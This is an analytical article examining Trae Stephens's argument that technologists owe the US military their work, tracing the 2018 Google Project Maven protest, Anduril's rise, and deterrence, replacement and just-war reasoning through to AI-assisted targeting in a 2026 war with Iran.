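# Trae Stephens on Silicon Valley's duty to work with the military after Project Maven

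## The Google protest of 2018 and Stephens's place in the dispute

Trae Stephens is an American venture capitalist and the executive chairman of Anduril Industries, which makes drones, missiles and surveillance systems for the US military and its allies. Since 2018 he has argued publicly that people who build technology have a duty to work with the American military, and that refusing is not neutral. The argument grew out of a protest at Google in the spring of that year. Several thousand employees asked the company to drop its contract under Project Maven, the Pentagon program that first used AI to identify objects in drone video. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. The episode became the best-known American case of abstention, a company's or worker's refusal to build technology for the military.

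### What Google was building

Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work wanted to relieve the military's video analysts, who had far more drone footage than they could watch. Under the memo, the new team would first automate part of the sorting of drone video in the campaign against ISIS. It would label footage, build or buy algorithms that detect and classify objects and raise alerts, and fit them into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. The Pentagon planned from the start for the team to extend similar tools to other areas of defense intelligence once that first task succeeded.

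Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, described the project in a 2017 talk reported in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The algorithms would begin with 38 classes of objects, and Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He said that there was no finished product for the government to buy and that the only way to assemble one was with commercial partners. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", but he said the aim was to "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", which is hard to reconcile with the assurances Google later gave its staff. The team started with six people. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, its tools were soon in use in the fight against ISIS, whereas most defense programs take years or decades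 to reach the field.

Google signed the Project Maven contract in September 2017. Diane Greene, the head of its cloud business, later described the work as "low-res object identification" on drone footage, intended to save lives. Employees who opposed the contract called it a customized surveillance engine that detects vehicles and other objects, tracks their motion and passes the results to the Defense Department. Both descriptions fit the software, which marked things in video for a person to look at. According to an internal timeline obtained for The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), the initial focus was detection, classification and limited tracking, and the engineers were considering "more challenging use-cases". In October 2017 a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the Air Force analysts who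 would use the product.

Greene told a staff meeting that the Maven contract was worth "only" $9 million, but emails from Google's own defense sales team put the total at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. According to one email, spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year" as the program grew. The Intercept took this as Google's expected revenue, though the wording leaves it unclear whether the sum was Google's share or the budget of the whole program. The sales team valued Maven mostly as a way to win more Pentagon business. Its emails tied the project to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, which included JEDI, a single contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. One executive was delighted that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's security certification.

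Google also kept quiet about the deal. The contract went through an intermediary, ECS Federal, and barred press releases without mutual consent. Fei-Fei Li, then head scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues that AI weapons would be "red meat to the media". Another executive predicted that the news would get out anyway and suggested releasing it on Google's terms. Google did not announce it, and most of its staff learned of the project from colleagues or the press.

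### From the letter to the AI principles

Google engineer Liz Fong-Jones drew attention to Maven in an internal blog post. Concern spread from there, and many engineers feared that the military would use the technology to single out people to kill, according to an account on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI. The news site Gizmodo made the contract public in March 2018. Google answered that the system flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

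Google employees responded with a letter to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which the New York Times published in early April. More than 3,100 employees had signed it by 4 April, according to The Washington Times (2018). The letter opens, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signers asked Pichai to cancel the project immediately, and to adopt and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology".

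Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reprints the letter in full, including the reasons Stephens would have to answer. Greene had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers' main argument was that this excluded only "a narrow set of direct applications", because Google was building the tool for a military that could easily use it to help with those tasks once it was delivered. They also wrote that Google "cannot outsource the moral responsibility" for its technologies to third parties, and that helping the US government with surveillance that might have lethal outcomes was "not acceptable".

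Much of the letter, though, is about Google's interests. The signers warned that the contract would "irreparably damage" the company's brand, make hiring harder and reduce the trust of users, who already worried about biased and weaponized AI. They also anticipated the objection that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too, and answered that Google's history, its motto "don't be evil" and its reach into billions of lives set it apart. Because this argument is specific to Google, it doesn't show that the United States should go without the technology, or that another company would be wrong to supply it. The letter also doesn't mention any other country's military, an omission that defenders of military work would use against it.

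Tech workers circulated a second petition, aimed at IBM, Microsoft and Amazon as well as Google. A group of researchers published an open letter objecting to an alliance between companies holding personal data on people across the globe and "one country's military". Gray (2018) quotes the letter at some length in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*. The researchers' objection is harder to dismiss as brand management, and it applies to any company with users abroad.

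Greene tried to calm employees at a staff meeting in April. She said Google was drafting ethical principles and would take on no further work of this kind without them, and that she was sorry the company had signed the Maven contract before it had any. Fortune, citing the trade publication Defense One, reported that some employees left the meeting still worried about JEDI. In mid-May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning. Their reasons included the ethics of drone warfare and management's handling of their concerns; one said they had been "less and less impressed with the response". Reporting by The Intercept and Bloomberg also supports a figure of about twelve resignations, though some later coverage says "dozens". By the start of June the letter had more than 4,000 signatures.

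On Friday 1 June Greene told the cloud division that the contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven". Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), a Bloomberg report, has the fullest account of the dates. Gizmodo's sources in the room said she explained that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduces their account. If they reported her accurately, she was conceding that the contract had done Google too much harm, but not that the work was wrong. Greene (2018) conceded no more than that publicly in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*, where she defended the contract's purpose, said that Google Cloud "honors its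 contracts", and confirmed that it would seek no more of them under Maven.

Her post accompanied the principles themselves, which Google published on 7 June. They list four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks;
- weapons, and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to help directly in injuring them;
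- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google also said it would keep working with the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, complained that nobody could tell which weapons had injury as their "principal purpose", or which norms Google had in mind. Google's principles might well have permitted Maven, the contract that prompted them. Maven's software, which marks vehicles in drone video, is arguably a surveillance tool first, so the rule on weapons does not clearly cover it. The rule on surveillance covers it only if the drone program breaks norms that Google never specified.

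The protesters got less than they asked for. Google did not cancel the project or swear off military work, but it did end its part in Maven and make a public promise on weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the company kept this promise on its website until February 2025. These concessions alarmed people who wanted Silicon Valley closer to the Pentagon. An Army major, ML Cavanaugh, had already answered the protesters' letter in the Wall Street Journal, arguing that Google and the military had interests in common. Stephens and Luckey joined the dispute a few months later, with a company of their own.

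### Stephens and Anduril

Google staff warned in their letter that Maven would put the company in the ranks of "companies like Palantir, Raytheon and General Dynamics". Stephens began his career in technology at Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for intelligence agencies and the military. He was in his last year of high school on 11 September 2001, and gave up a plan to become a journalist to serve his country instead. He studied Arabic and computational linguistics, then worked in US intelligence for an agency that Renbarger (2024) does not name in *The Investor Who Called Defense Tech’s Big Moment*. He left to become an early employee of Palantir, and later moved to Founders Fund, the venture capital firm of Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel. After the 2016 election he served on Donald Trump's transition team for the Defense Department.

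He founded Anduril in 2017 with Palmer Luckey, Brian Schimpf, Joseph Chen and Matt Grimm. Luckey was already famous for having started, at 19, the virtual-reality company Oculus, which Facebook bought for more than $2 billion. According to the introduction to Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*, a 2026 interview, the founders meant to develop weapons at their own expense and sell them finished, instead of waiting for the Pentagon to commission them. This put them in competition with the primes, the few large, long-established contractors (such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing) that hold most major US weapons contracts.

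Arena describes "a strict taboo around defense in the Valley" at the time, and Renbarger also writes that start-up investors did not welcome military technology. Both pieces are admiring profiles, and their account needs qualifying because the management of the big firms wanted military business. Google's sales team called the competition for Maven a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights", with Amazon among the contenders, and Gray notes that more than 100 companies attended a Maven industry event in October 2017. The resistance came from engineers and, to some extent, investors. These two groups matter most to a young company, which needs to hire engineers and raise money from investors.

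Stephens has a large financial stake in the argument, both as a co-founder of Anduril and through Founders Fund, which invested in the company. In August 2018 Anduril was about a year old. The Free Press called it an $8.5 billion company when Luckey was 31, so in 2023 or 2024. In May 2026 it raised $5 billion at a valuation of $61 billion, after more than doubling its revenue in 2025 to $2.2 billion. Dina (2026), in *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*, reports that in October 2026 it let current and former employees sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $90 billion. That is roughly forty times its 2025 revenue. The price makes sense only if buyers expect military orders to keep growing fast, and the US Defense Department is among Anduril's largest customers.

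Stephens's stake in a weapons start-up doesn't make him wrong, and his interest in the subject predates it. The stake also gives him conflicting incentives, because a weapons start-up benefits when Google stays out of its market but suffers when good engineers think weapons work is shameful. Telling Silicon Valley to work with the military invites both competitors and recruits, and the recruits were probably worth more to a company still hiring its early staff. It makes sense to check his factual claims, especially those about what the military needs and who can supply it, against people who don't share the stake.

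Luckey and Stephens co-wrote "Silicon Valley should stop ostracizing the military", which The Washington Post published on 8 August 2018, two months after Google released its principles. Luckey announced the piece on his website in the first person singular and told readers that getting serious about national security would in many cases "mean picking sides".

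## The claim that refusing military work helps adversaries

In an op-ed, Luckey and Stephens granted that Google's protesters meant well. They wrote that tech workers want to build things "used to help, not harm", but that shunning the military "could have the opposite effect of what these protesters intend". The Intercept's *Defense Tech Startup Founded by Trump’s Most Prominent Silicon Valley Supporters Wins* (2019) quotes the passage and reports that Anduril was starting its own work on Project Maven as the op-ed went to print, which the two men did not mention in it.

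Their argument has six steps:

1. American technological superiority deters other countries from starting wars.
2. AI will decide which country holds that superiority.
3. The United States needs its best engineers to keep it, and many of them work on things like advertising.
4. Rival governments enlist their own engineers.
5. An American who refuses therefore doesn't stop the race, and makes it easier for rivals to win.
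6. Whoever leads in military AI will set the ethical norms for its use.

Stephens and his co-author concluded that technology companies that want peace should stand with the American military. They also conceded that a decision to kill needs human direction. An engineer could therefore accept the whole argument and still refuse to build a weapon that chooses and kills people on its own.

### Deterrence and the arms race

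Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. In a simple model, a government attacks if p × G − L is greater than the value it puts on peace, where p is its chance of winning, G its gain from victory and L its losses from fighting. Better American weapons lower p and raise L, making an attack less attractive. The Heritage Foundation's *Google Searching for Moral High Ground in the Wrong Places* applied this reasoning to Google in 2018, warning that its efforts to avoid contributing to wars might make future wars "more likely and costly".

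But an arms race also changes the value of peace. If China's leaders expect the American lead to grow, they expect to be weaker and easier to coerce in five years, so fighting now looks less bad by comparison. The danger is greatest when the side that strikes first gains a large advantage. Shaun Maguire, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, thinks the 2026 war with Iran showed such an advantage. "You can cripple air defenses and a lot of defensive capabilities very rapidly," he said in Responsible Statecraft's *Iran is real, but defense techies still prefer war gaming China*. He wanted the United States to apply the lesson in other theaters. Chinese planners can draw the same lesson, and each side knows that the other can draw it too.

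Stephens answered the arms-race objection in a 2024 interview with WIRED by appealing to deterrence. That answer works if a rival fears losing a war more than it fears falling behind, which is what the two sides disagree about. He gives a better answer in Sourcery's *Trae Stephens on Anduril's Origins, Palantir DNA, Just War Theory*, where he says "the factory is the weapon". If the United States can visibly replace its losses, a rival has less reason to hope that a quick first strike will settle the war. This kind of deterrence creates less pressure to strike early than a race for better targeting software does. But it depends mostly on factories, such as the $1 billion plant in Ohio where Anduril began production in March 2026, so it gives a Google engineer little reason to feel needed.

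Others put the argument as a prisoner's dilemma. In it, each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither armed. The Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, by an opponent of autonomous weapons, presents the other side's case that if the United States holds back, it cedes ground to Russia and China, so its only realistic option is to use the weapons as morally as it can. The model supports arming as long as the two sides can't make and verify an agreement, but it also gives both a reason to want one. Its players are also governments rather than companies. When Google left Maven, the United States did not disarm, because the Pentagon kept the program and could hire another company.

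A cruder objection is that technological superiority has not won America's wars. A writer for Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, cites its losses in Iraq and Afghanistan to poorer and less technologically advanced opponents. This is a fair reply to the claim that better technology brings victory, but Luckey and Stephens mainly wanted to prevent a war with a major power, and losses to insurgents don't show whether better technology can do that.

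### Whether a refusal moves the balance

Military leaders credit Maven with greatly reducing the time it takes to find and strike targets, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. AI therefore matters in war, as Luckey and Stephens predicted, but it is much less clear that AI will decide who leads. The war in Iran has raised concerns about munitions supplies and cheap drones, and neither problem is mainly a shortage of AI researchers. By late March 2026 the United States and Israel had used more than 11,000 munitions in Iran, and the founder of one weapons company told Responsible Statecraft that sending the stockpile to the Middle East "undercuts deterrence in the Pacific". Other founders admired Iran's cheap Shahed drones.

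The claim about engineers has some support. In Defense One's *The Divide Between Silicon Valley and Washington Is a National-Security Threat*, an executive at a major technology firm says that none of its engineers had ever seen anyone from the military. The essay also describes a focus group of Stanford computer science students who shook their heads at the Pentagon's usual pitch, that industry offers money and government offers a mission. They thought they could do more good outside government. Will Roper, then in charge of buying technology for the Air Force, complained that the government made it "damn difficult to get in and out". Engineers stay away because of bureaucracy, location and a bad recruiting pitch as well as conscience, and appeals to duty don't fix those other problems.

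Few people refused on principle. A commentary in War on the Rocks puts the signers of the Google letter at about five percent of the workforce, and Anduril boasted in a paper for the government that it had hired engineers from Google, SpaceX and Tesla. Luckey has called such objectors a "vocal minority", but he also complained that many good engineers were "stuck in Silicon Valley at companies that don't want to work on national security". His two complaints are consistent only if a small minority can set a company's policy. A minority did so at Google, at least for Maven, so the protest could keep more engineers from defense work than those who signed.

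The step about rivals may be the strongest of the six. China's party state "mandates civil-military cooperation", according to a Hoover Institution study, and engineers there have far less room to organize against a military contract, so an American refusal is unlikely to lead to a matching one in China. According to the same study, however, Chinese innovation is not solely directed by the state, so mandated cooperation can't explain all of China's progress. *Anduril Industries Co-Founders Discuss Technology and the Future of National Security* (Dougherty, 2019) reports that Luckey and Stephens gave another explanation at Georgetown University in January 2019. They said that China concentrates its investment in a few promising companies, while the United States spreads its money out. This is a complaint about how the Pentagon spends, which Google's employees had no say in.

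On 24 March 2026, Stephens gave a speech called "Broken Bureaucracies vs. The Tyranny of Technologists: Who Will Save The West?" at the Hill and Valley Forum, a Washington conference for technology executives and politicians. He said that Chinese military documents began to discuss AI weapons in the early 2010s, when Americans were "arguing about whether or not tech wanted to work with the Pentagon" (Munis, 2026, *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy*). The dates don't fit this account well. The Pentagon opened its Silicon Valley office in 2015 and founded Maven in 2017, and the Google protest followed in 2018. Engineers had few such projects to refuse in the early 2010s, and the Pentagon itself caused much of the delay.

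He also said that while engineers were resisting Maven, parts of the technology establishment were helping China to become "stronger, richer and more capable", as Stone reported for Reuters. (Responsible Statecraft has "more emboldened than ever".) This groups together two different acts. An engineer who leaves a Pentagon project gives China nothing directly, whereas a company that sells to China or builds for its government does. Google could be accused of both in 2018, when, as Defense One describes, it dropped Maven and declined to bid on the JEDI cloud contract while helping to develop a censored search engine for China. Anyone who refuses the Pentagon on ethical grounds and then helps Beijing censor its citizens deserves Stephens's criticism. But the company people at the 2026 forum had most in mind was the chipmaker Nvidia, which had approval from the American and Chinese governments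 to sell advanced AI chips to China. Munis also reports charges over an alleged scheme to smuggle $2.5 billion worth of its chips there. Any help those chips give China's army does not come from Americans refusing to work for the Pentagon.

It is unclear how large the American lead is. "We're playing catch-up here," Stephens told the forum. At the same event Shyam Sankar, a senior executive at Palantir, called AI "an American birthright" and said that China has it only by training its models on the outputs of American ones. Both can be right if Stephens meant weapons and Sankar meant commercial models. A gap between commercial models is a poor measure of military strength, which also depends on sensors, missiles, trained crews and software that works when an enemy is jamming it. China showed uncrewed combat aircraft and large uncrewed submarines at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but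 a parade is little evidence of how well they work. The Free Press' *Palmer Luckey and Bari Weiss on the Future of American Power* claims, without giving a source, that the United States loses almost every war game the Pentagon runs against China. Even if that is true, the results of such games depend on distance and missile stocks as well as AI.

Where the lead is shrinking, there are other possible causes. At a 2026 event of the Reagan Institute, a conservative policy center, panelists discussed recruitment by China and cuts to university research funding. Google's exit may have done some harm, perhaps by making military work look shameful to a generation of graduates. That effect would be hard to measure, and Stephens has offered no measurement of it. The claim that refusal helps adversaries is plausible if most of the industry refuses for years, but it is weak if one company refuses and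 weaker still if one engineer does.

### Whether the leader sets the norms

Luckey stated the last step of the argument bluntly at a conference in Lisbon in November 2018: "Technological superiority is a prerequisite for ethical superiority." Asked about a digital Geneva Convention, he said he had "no hopes" that one would stop China from watching its citizens, and very little confidence that it would stop Russia from building weapons that fire without human intervention. A country that has fallen behind does have little leverage over how others fight, because it can't offer to give up weapons it doesn't have.

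A country that is ahead also has to follow the norms it wants others to adopt, because other militaries can see what it does. The two founders' public statements on this are hard to reconcile. In the op-ed they accepted that killing needs human direction, but according to The Intercept's summary of his interviews, Luckey has argued that the United States should be trusted to use AI "without any ethical constraints". An engineer who believed the op-ed would want to know which position the company held.

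Critics of Maven wanted to set norms through an international ban. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) campaigns against autonomous weapons. Its 2018 open letter from academics, *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, had 1,179 signatures by 25 June, including those of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Terry Winograd. The signers wanted Google to pledge never to help build autonomous weapons, and to support an international ban. That year 26 countries, including China, said they would back some form of ban, according to the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military*. China supported banning the use of the weapons but not their development, so Luckey had reason to be suspicious. But the risk that rivals might cheat is not enough reason to dismiss a treaty, since governments write inspection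 rules into arms treaties because they expect some cheating. A better objection than Luckey's is that software is harder to inspect than missile silos.

The war with Iran has made the claim about norms harder to defend. By March 2026, 166 members of Congress had signed letters asking the Pentagon whether AI had played a part in a strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab that killed 180 children. The Pentagon was still investigating, so the strike isn't yet evidence that AI failed. But a country that leads in military AI does little to set a norm of accountability if it can't quickly say whether AI helped choose a target.

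### How strong a duty follows

Even if the argument succeeds, it could support any of three conclusions: that military work is permissible, that refusing it is not neutral, or that refusing it is wrong. Only the third amounts to a duty to do the work.

In 2018 Luckey and Stephens came close to saying that refusal is wrong. They wrote that companies that want peace "should stand with, not against" the defense community, as though anyone who stayed out of it stood against it. Eight years later Stephens was more careful. He told the Hill and Valley Forum that "there is nothing wrong with abstaining from working with the government", but still maintained that "there is no moral neutrality in that decision." He also harshly criticized companies that avoid subjects like war to "score points with the public", but that criticism of their motive doesn't apply to someone who refuses out of conviction.

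His 2024 remark to WIRED about a "moral obligation" to benefit humanity doesn't restore the stronger claim. Philosophers call this an imperfect duty, meaning that a person must do some good but has wide latitude in choosing how. A nurse meets it, and so does an engineer who makes cars safer. To turn it into a duty to take a Pentagon contract, Stephens would need to show that the engineer could do nothing else as valuable. He doesn't seem to believe this of himself, since the author's note to his essay *Silicon Valley and Washington Must Build Together* (2026), published six days after the speech, lists him as a co-founder of Sol, which makes a wearable e-reader.

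Another argument for taking part has nothing to do with China. An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that some of the moral guidance on technology "will need to come directly from entrepreneurs and companies", because government no longer controls its development. That is a good reason for engineers to involve themselves in military questions, including by signing letters of protest.

The remaining claim, that refusing military work isn't neutral, has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, refusing has foreseeable effects on the balance of power, and people who refuse should take them into account. This is true, but it also applies to nearly every career choice. An engineer who spends ten years on advertising without ever thinking about the Pentagon withholds just as much from the military as a protester does. Supplying the military isn't neutral either, so by the same standard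 Anduril's engineers must take into account what their customers do with the products.

The strong version of the claim, which Luckey suggested when he wrote of "picking sides", is that refusing military work means siding with the adversary. Many moral traditions reject this because they judge intended harm more severely than harm that is merely foreseen. A doctor who refuses to take part in executions may foresee that someone less skilled will do it, but doesn't thereby side with that person. Stephens's best reply is his line about effects the protesters did not "intend", which concedes that they weren't siding with anyone and appeals to their own wish for peace. That appeal should trouble a protester who wants fewer deaths, but it is much less persuasive to one who objects to taking part in the killing at all.

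The claim also doesn't answer people who accept some wars and reject others. The academics who signed the ICRAC letter were worried about particular operations, including "signature strikes", in which the military targets people based on patterns in surveillance footage instead of known acts. They noted that the legality of these strikes was disputed. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered reluctant engineers at the time by saying, "Hey, we're the good guys." Stephens told Sourcery that nobody can be a pacifist without a government that holds a monopoly on violence. That may be a good argument against pacifists, but people can oppose signature strikes without being pacifists. In the same interview he appealed to just war theory, the ethical tradition concerned with when going to war is justified and how a war may be fought. He explained its requirement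 of a just cause in terms of how good the information is and whether an action will solve the problem. In the tradition itself, a just cause is a morally sufficient reason for fighting, such as defense against an attack, and an army can lack one even if its information is perfect.

In a 2019 New York Times column, Lucas Kunce, a Marine, argued that technology workers should want the military to have the best tools even if they disagree with its current wars, according to Washington Technology's *Military-wary tech workers should listen to this Marine* (2019). This is reasonable, since the people who fight don't choose the war, and a country has to start building its defenses before it needs them. But engineers who accept the argument have to trust future governments with what they build. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir and has invested in Anduril, is proud of his work for the military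 after 2001, but in *Our Duties as Defense Technologists* he concedes that the wars "kept going beyond what anyone imagined", cost about $8 trillion and left the public confused about what they had achieved. Maven's use also expanded. An engineer who joined it in 2017 to help sort drone video in the campaign against ISIS was contributing to a system that, by 2026, was recommending weapons for strikes on Iran.

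## The claim that someone else will build it, and build it worse

In 2018 Anduril's position was that it would not build lethal weapons. By 2024 it was building them, and when WIRED asked Stephens why, he said that "someone's going to do that anyway" and that Anduril believed it could do it best. This is the replacement argument, that refusing a job does little good because someone else will do it, perhaps worse. Stephens needs to show both that another supplier would step in and that it would do worse work, because if the other supplier is just as good, it makes no difference whether Anduril takes part.

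Anduril gave up its 2018 position in the fall of 2022, when it announced a version of its Altius drone that circles over an area until an operator sends it into a target. Stephens told the journalist Kara Swisher in a 2023 interview, Intelligencer's *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare*, that Altius was the first Anduril product "where something explodes". He hesitated to call it the company's first weapon, because plenty of weapons don't explode and the military had already used Anduril's systems "for tactical purposes". If he is right, the 2018 position was narrower than it sounded.

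The replacement argument can't explain the change by itself. The large defense contractors were already making missiles in 2018, so someone else was going to build them even then. The need may have grown after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, or Anduril may have become more confident that it could beat the competition. Only the second explanation bears on whether Anduril can "do it best", and it can be checked.

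### The primes as the likely replacement

Stephens has a low opinion of the companies that would do the work instead. He told Intelligencer that after the Cold War the secretary of defense called the defense industry to a meeting, since nicknamed the Last Supper, and told it to consolidate or die. He said the surviving companies divide the Pentagon's money so evenly that they behave like an index fund, and that they build every system from scratch. He also said the Pentagon tacitly agreed to keep newcomers out, even when SpaceX offered launches for a fraction of what the prime contractors charged.

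In his 2026 interview with Arena, Stephens also cited figures from the war with Iran. The United States fired about 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the first few weeks but makes only a few hundred a year. It used more than half of its Patriot interceptors, which cost about $3 million each, some of them against $60,000 drones. Industry can make about 685 Patriots a year. Stephens was scathing about Boeing's $20 billion contract to develop the F-47 fighter, asking whether it was "TARP funding for Boeing", a reference to the 2008 bank bailout. He said Anduril would make 7,000 of its low-cost Barracuda-500 cruise missiles in 2027.

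The shortage is real, and other people in the industry worry about it too. But the 7,000 missiles are only planned, and the Ohio factory had not begun making them when Stephens gave the interview. A cruise missile also can't replace a Patriot, which shoots down incoming missiles and aircraft. Stephens suggested that the Pentagon was bailing out Boeing, but the only evidence he offered was the timing of the award and Boeing's poor record on other projects. He also competes with Boeing for the same budget.

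The argument has a bigger gap. Weapons that are expensive and slow to build are worse for the Pentagon, but not obviously worse for the people they are fired at. An engineer who doesn't want to add to the killing might prefer a replacement that delivers fewer missiles and takes longer to do it. To persuade that engineer, Stephens has to show that the replacement's weapons would do more harm, and for this he relies on just war theory.

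### Precision and just war theory

Just war theory, usually traced to Saint Augustine, covers whether a war may be fought and how. Its main rules for how to fight are discrimination, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain.

Stephens's claim is mostly about these rules. He told Sourcery that weapons grew more lethal until the atomic bomb, and then humanity decided "I don't think we want to do this" and began to make them more accurate. In his view, autonomous machines would continue the trend and take soldiers out of "dull, dirty, dangerous" jobs. This history is loose, since wars fought with conventional weapons killed millions of people after 1945, including in Korea and Vietnam.

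His examples are better. He contrasted the Altius drone, whose operator can look through its camera before deciding to strike, with the unguided artillery that kills civilians and leaves craters across farmland in Ukraine. He also cited the 2022 strike in Kabul on Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda. The United States used a missile with no explosive, and according to Stephens nobody else was injured.

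If a drone replaces an artillery barrage on the same target, fewer bystanders should die. But the Kabul strike also depended on knowing who was in the house. A missile that lands within a meter of its aim point will still kill the wrong people if someone chose the wrong aim point. And if precise strikes are cheap and fast, commanders may order more of them, which could increase the total harm even if each strike is safer.

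### How the two claims pull against each other

The replacement argument is hard to reconcile with Stephens's other claim, that refusing military work helps America's adversaries. If an equally good replacement arrives on time, the military loses nothing and adversaries gain nothing. If no replacement arrives, the military loses something, but then the claim that someone else will do the work is false. Both claims can be true only if the replacement comes later or does worse work.

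An invented example shows how much depends on the details. Suppose the military now makes 200 strikes a year and hits the wrong target in 5 percent of them, or 10 a year. A new targeting system would let it make 1,000 strikes a year. The best company could deliver the system in one year, with an error rate of 2 percent. The table counts wrong strikes over five years, first under these assumptions and then as if the military would make 1,000 strikes a year with or without the system.

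| What happens | System ready after | Error rate of new system | Wrong strikes if the system adds strikes | Wrong strikes if the number is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best company accepts | 1 year | 2% | 90 | 130 |
| It refuses; an equal replacement steps in | 1 year | 2% | 90 | 130 |
| It refuses; the replacement is late but as accurate | 3 years | 2% | 70 | 190 |
| It refuses; the replacement is late and less accurate | 3 years | 4% | 110 | 230 |
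| It refuses; nobody builds the system | never | none | 50 | 250 |

If the replacement is late and less accurate, the military in the first version spends three years with its old methods (3 × 10 = 30 wrong strikes) and two with the new system (2 × 1,000 × 4% = 80), for a total of 110. The refusal has delayed the military's switch to a new system by two years and led to 20 more wrong strikes, so both of Stephens's claims hold. But if the replacement's error rate were below 3 percent, refusal would lead to fewer wrong strikes than acceptance, simply because the delay reduced the number of strikes.

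When the number of strikes is fixed, the worst outcome becomes that nobody builds the system, and refusing is harmful unless an equally good replacement builds it. So the disagreement depends heavily on whether better-targeted strikes replace ones the military would have made anyway or add to them. Stephens's comparison with artillery assumes the former. The numbers leave out any war that the new system might deter, and the deaths of intended targets, which a pacifist would count as a harm.

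### Maven after Google

Someone else did take over Project Maven. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, say Colonel Cukor had wanted Google to build a kind of "Google Earth for war", a digital map on which a user could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. When Google didn't renew its contract, he pitched the idea to Palantir, whose software he already trusted. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, now have the resulting Maven Smart System, which takes in about 179 data feeds.

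Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the project, does not say how long Google's exit delayed it, if at all. The difficulties she describes had other causes. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms were poorly suited to snow and tanks, and American teams had to collect more satellite images and retrain the algorithms overnight. Google would have faced the same data problem. So the prediction in the replacement argument came true, but in a way that makes Google's exit look less harmful to the military than Stephens suggests.

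It is harder to say whether Palantir did the work worse, because nobody can inspect the system Google would have built. The outcome was bad from the protesters' point of view, because the tool helped with strikes, as they had feared, and did so without their involvement. But Cukor had originally wanted a targeting map from Google, so its engineers might well have built much the same thing if Google had stayed.

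Weapons that the Pentagon developed largely on its own offer better support for "worse." Bateman and Manson discuss Goalkeeper, an attack drone launched from ships, and Whiplash, which turns jet skis into armed robot boats. The Navy's research office and others built them with some commercial technology. Manson reports that efforts to get autonomous drones to recognize targets have not succeeded so far, partly because algorithms arrive late and offices fight each other. The government evidently won't wait for willing companies, and what it builds without them can be poor. But a refusal can therefore also delay such weapons for years, as many of the protesters wanted.

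The 2026 war with Iran gives some evidence on the number of strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries use such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. By July the American commander was reportedly warning Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. The United States has fought large bombing campaigns without AI, so Maven can't account for all of these strikes. Still, the pattern looks more like the table's first column of totals than its second, and that is a problem for the idea that more precise machines make war less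 harmful.

### The school in Minab

At least one American missile hit the girls' school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. That matches AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, which reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted at least 178 civilians killed in two strikes, 22 of them in another city, Lamerd. Iranian state media gave higher figures, and AP notes that there is no final count. The figure of 180 children that circulated in March now looks too high.

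The Pentagon has not released its findings, so AI's part in the strike remains uncertain. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer, says that in March investigators looked at whether AI models or other data tools were to blame. Officials thought this unlikely and suspected ordinary human error. They said Claude, Anthropic's AI model, works with Maven to identify "points of interest" but doesn't directly create targets. Later press reports, which O'Connor summarizes, listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

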